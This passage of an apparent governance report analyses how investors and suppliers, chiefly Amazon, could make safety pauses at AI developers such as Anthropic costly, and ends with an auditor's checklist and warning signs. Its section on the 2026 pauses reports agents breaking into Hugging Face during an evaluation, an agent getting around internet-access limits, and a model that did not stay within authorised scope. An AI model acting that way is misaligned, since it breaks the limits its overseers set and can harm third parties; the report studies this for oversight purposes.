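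Amazon's offer of finance lasts for 30 months after a listing, until about May 2029. A developer that must accept staged payments should ask for a similar end date and avoid depending on the last payment.

Amazon has more influence as a supplier. Anthropic cannot cancel the $110bn contract unless Amazon seriously breaches it. According to Mint's *Explained*, if Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it pays the difference. It is unclear from the published accounts how often the companies measure the shortfall. If they measure it once, at the end of ten years, Anthropic could use less computing during a pause and make up the spending later. If they measure it every year and Anthropic stops using Amazon's machines for a quarter, it could owe about $2.75bn for computing it did not use.

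Anthropic expected Amazon to supply nearly one gigawatt by the end of 2026. If Amazon delivered late, Anthropic might find it hard to tell whether the cause was a shortage of power equipment or a decision to favour Amazon's own models.

Amazon also helps sell Claude. According to Business Standard, Anthropic made 11% of its sales through Amazon and Google in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. With Microsoft included, the share was 48% in the first half of 2026. The cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025, and at the end of that year they were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909m that customers owed Anthropic. They can also see Anthropic's prices and terms. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that these partners could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing.

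| What Amazon has | How it could matter in a pause | How strong it looks |
|---|---|---|
| $15bn still to pay | A missed milestone could delay a payment. | Weak while Anthropic holds so much cash |
| Computing supply | Amazon could deliver new machines more slowly. | Strong, because replacements take a long time |
| A sales channel | Amazon could promote another model while Anthropic held one back. | Moderate, because Anthropic also sells directly and through rivals |
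| Knowledge of prices and terms | Amazon could use it when negotiating or competing. | Moderate, and hard to detect |

Amazon also has reasons not to use these powers. At the listing price, its existing shares in Anthropic were worth about $159bn. It has built a data-centre campus, Rainier, to train and run Anthropic's models, and would have to find other uses for the campus if it drove Anthropic away. Carrying out a threat to cut off supply would therefore be expensive for both companies. A less visible method, such as giving another customer priority for new chips, would cost Amazon less.

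Amazon's large holding also gives it a strong reason to care about delays. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports $16.8bn of gains in the first quarter of 2026 that Amazon attributes mainly to Anthropic, against a total pre-tax profit of $39.8bn. The next quarter, Amazon marked up its Anthropic preferred shares by about $50.5bn, according to AllMind. A 10% drop from the listing price would cut the value of its present holding by about $16bn. Amazon still gets paid as a supplier during a pause, but it might lose more on its shares from the market's reaction than it earns from the cloud contract in a year.

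On this evidence, Amazon cannot stop Anthropic from pausing, but even without votes it could make a long pause more expensive, mainly through computing and sales. Its position is much weaker than Microsoft's was at OpenAI in the early years, because Anthropic has several suppliers and a lot of cash.

### What a pause costs

The cash a developer needs during a pause differs from what the pause costs it. In the hypothetical $40bn project, the developer pays $1.5bn of rent each quarter. Under a take-or-pay contract, it would owe that rent whether or not it paused, so the pause costs only what the machines would have earned. But the developer still has to find the $1.5bn, and if it can't, someone else may decide when the pause ends.

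Anthropic's payments due within twelve months average about $17.5bn a quarter, or 13% of the cash and short-term investments it held in September. Its third-quarter revenue nearly matched an average quarter's payments, though it also has to pay staff and other bills. The cash it needs in a pause therefore depends mainly on whether sales continue.

The table uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to estimate how different three-month stops would affect the company. The 30% share of sales in the third row is invented.

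| What stops | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Training | Sales continue, and about $3bn of computing is free for other work. |
| The next release | Current sales continue, but growth may slow. If growth stopped completely, revenue would be about $8bn lower than at the recent pace. |
| The newest model, bringing in 30% of sales | Anthropic loses about $5bn if no customer switches to an older model. |
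| All sales | Anthropic loses about $17bn. |

The first row comes from Tom's Hardware's estimate that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9bn of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took the other $3bn or so and brought in $16.3bn. If Anthropic could sell freed capacity for the same revenue per dollar of computing cost, it would need to sell only about a fifth of it to cover the $3bn. This is optimistic, since extra customers might pay less and some chips may not suit the work. Even so, pausing only training for a few months could come close to paying for itself.

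Training runs can take weeks or months, according to the prospectus cited by Financial Express. A developer can normally save its progress and resume later, so a short interruption need not waste completed work. The delay matters more, because a rival may release its next model first.

Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 gives some evidence about the financial effect of withdrawing a model. AllMind reports that on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer until 30 June. Its revenue for the quarter was $11.6bn, up from $4.7bn the quarter before. Customers could still use older models, and the new ones had been on sale so briefly that few businesses can have relied on them. Anthropic might have earned more without the shutdown, but losing its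 best models for 18 days did not cause a financial crisis.

A smaller developer could be in much more danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer in the $40bn project has $4bn in cash. Each quarter it earns $1bn from customers, pays $1.5bn in rent and spends $0.8bn on everything else.

- If sales continue, it uses $1.3bn a quarter and can last about nine months.
- If sales stop, it uses $2.3bn a quarter and can last about five months.
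- If sales continue and an investor makes a planned payment of $2bn, it can last about 14 months.

The investor in the last case can shorten the developer's period of independence by nearly five months without casting a vote. The same $2bn would cover Anthropic's commitments for about ten days. The same contract terms can therefore be harmless at one developer and give an investor something close to control at another, so an auditor has to repeat the calculation whenever the developer's cash or commitments change.

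### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

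In September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Internal tests had found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

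These decisions show that developers with large bills can stop some work, but the August pauses were short. Two weeks of rent at the hypothetical campus would be about $230m, and neither developer stopped selling its existing models. Shelving a finished model is more expensive, because the developer has already paid to train it and gets no sales in return. Outsiders also cannot tell how much OpenAI gave up out of concern for the public and how much to avoid lawsuits, new regulation or another embarrassing attack.

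Financiers seem to have remained willing to invest. On 29 September, the day after news broke that OpenAI was shelving the model, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30bn at a valuation of about $1.4tn, up from $852bn in March. Investors had not necessarily accepted those terms. Axios reported the same day, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70bn. If so, its sales kept growing strongly while it restricted training.

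Anthropic's listing supports the same conclusion. Investors had read about its summer pauses, and Dario Amodei had publicly called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic still sold its shares above the original price range, and they rose more than 34% on the first day. But the offer price valued the company at $1.5tn, according to The Tech Portal, less than the $2tn discussed in early October. The $1.5tn figure counts all shares that options and notes might create. Investors may have been worried about safety delays, slower growth in the third quarter or the price.

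Some investors may worry more about accidents than about pauses. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether the companies can keep growing. The newspaper also reported that Sam Altman had signalled OpenAI would not go ahead with its own listing amid mounting safety risks. A delayed listing keeps OpenAI free of public shareholders for longer but leaves it more dependent on private investors.

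Share prices and funding rounds are weak evidence about private pressure. An investor who dislikes a pause can call the chief executive, but the public may never hear about the call, and if it succeeds, it may prevent the pause that researchers would have studied.

### Pressure from investors or from rivals

Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause before any of these events. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of stronger models, once committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that under it Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By July the policy said the company remained "free to take measures such as pausing the development of our AI systems", according to AllMind.

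A promise to pause protects a company from investor pressure better than mere freedom to pause, because a manager can tell investors who complain that the company has no choice. Without the promise, the manager has to defend every decision to pause. But keeping the promise while rivals carried on might have left the most capable models in the hands of less careful companies. Anthropic's pauses in August also show that a developer may stop some work without having promised to.

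Anthropic's stated reason for the change is competition. thezvi reads the company's filing the same way: Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. On the day of the listing, Amodei said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." If a rival's progress counts as business pressure, that statement is hard to reconcile with declining to slow down alone.

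The timing is weak evidence that investors played a part. Anthropic announced a $30bn funding round on 12 February, twelve days before the new policy took effect. But it announced another large investment in April and a $65bn round in May, so almost any decision it made that spring would have fallen close to a funding deal. The investors in the February round had also agreed to invest before the policy took effect, although Anthropic may have discussed the change with them before they agreed.

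Investors and rivals often push a developer in the same direction. When a rival's new model threatens sales, the developer's shares lose value, which makes its next funding round harder. This pressure would remain even if investors had no votes and never mentioned safety, because managers can work out how a delay would affect the share price.

An auditor can sometimes tell whether competition or funding terms influenced a developer by comparing several decisions. Suppose a developer shortens its safety tests before three releases. If each release came just after a rival's launch and far from any payment date, competition is the more likely cause. If each came a week before an investor's milestone and no rival had released anything, the funding terms are more suspect. Three cases would not prove much, but the auditor would know which emails and meeting records to read first.

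Contracts can provide clearer evidence of influence than timing. If a payment depends on releasing a model by a certain date, an auditor does not need to guess what the investor wanted. The developer can also remove that term, but it can do little about a rival's launch.

### Questions for an auditor

The auditor should be independent of the investors and report to the mission body or the independent directors. The auditor needs the full contracts, including side letters, because summaries may leave out who has to meet a milestone or when a shortfall must be paid.

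1. What roles does each investor have? Count its shares, notes, loans, guarantees, computing contracts and share of the developer's sales together, along with those of related companies.
2. What would each investor gain or lose from a 90-day pause? Work this out separately for each role, since a supplier may be content while the same company's shareholding suffers.
3. How many months of the developer's bills could the investor leave unpaid by withholding money it has promised?
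4. Who decides whether a milestone has been met, and could a pause cause the developer to miss it?
5. How much computing could the investor withdraw or delay, and how long would a replacement take?
6. Do any payments, prices or rights depend on revenue, usage, a release date or access to new models?
7. How often does each minimum-spending contract measure a shortfall, and can the developer make it up later?
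8. What technical or commercial information does the investor receive, and which of its staff can see it?
9. Who spoke to the investor in the month before each important safety decision, and what did they discuss?
10. Can the developer pay for a 90-day pause from its own cash, with existing sales and with no sales at all?
11. When did the developer last choose caution at a real cost to itself, and how did the investor respond?

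Answering the tenth question takes a rehearsal as well as a calculation. The finance team should pick a date, assume that training stops that morning, and list every payment due, every contract the pause would affect and every outsider whose agreement the company would need. If the list includes an investor with no votes, that investor has influence that the share register does not show.

The auditor can then place each investor in one of three groups. Some can only complain, and the developer should record their requests. Others can make a pause expensive, so the developer should hold more cash or find a second supplier. The third group can make a pause impossible. The developer should treat these investors as having control, regardless of how their role is labeled in the contract, and change the terms before accepting more of their money.

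### Warning signs

- An investor's milestone falls within weeks of a planned release, and nobody can explain why that date was chosen.
- The developer shortens a safety test shortly before a payment or a funding round.
- Board papers discuss what a supplier will accept before they discuss whether a model is safe.
- An investor with no right to technical information knows about a delay before the public does.
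- A supplier delivers late after a disagreement, while its other customers receive their machines on time.
- The developer replaces a promise with an option, or makes a safety rule depend on what rivals do, while negotiating for money.
- Managers plan on receiving a conditional payment and have no budget without it.
- The finance team cannot say what a three-month pause would cost.
- Over several years, every recorded safety decision has also been the one that investors would have preferred.
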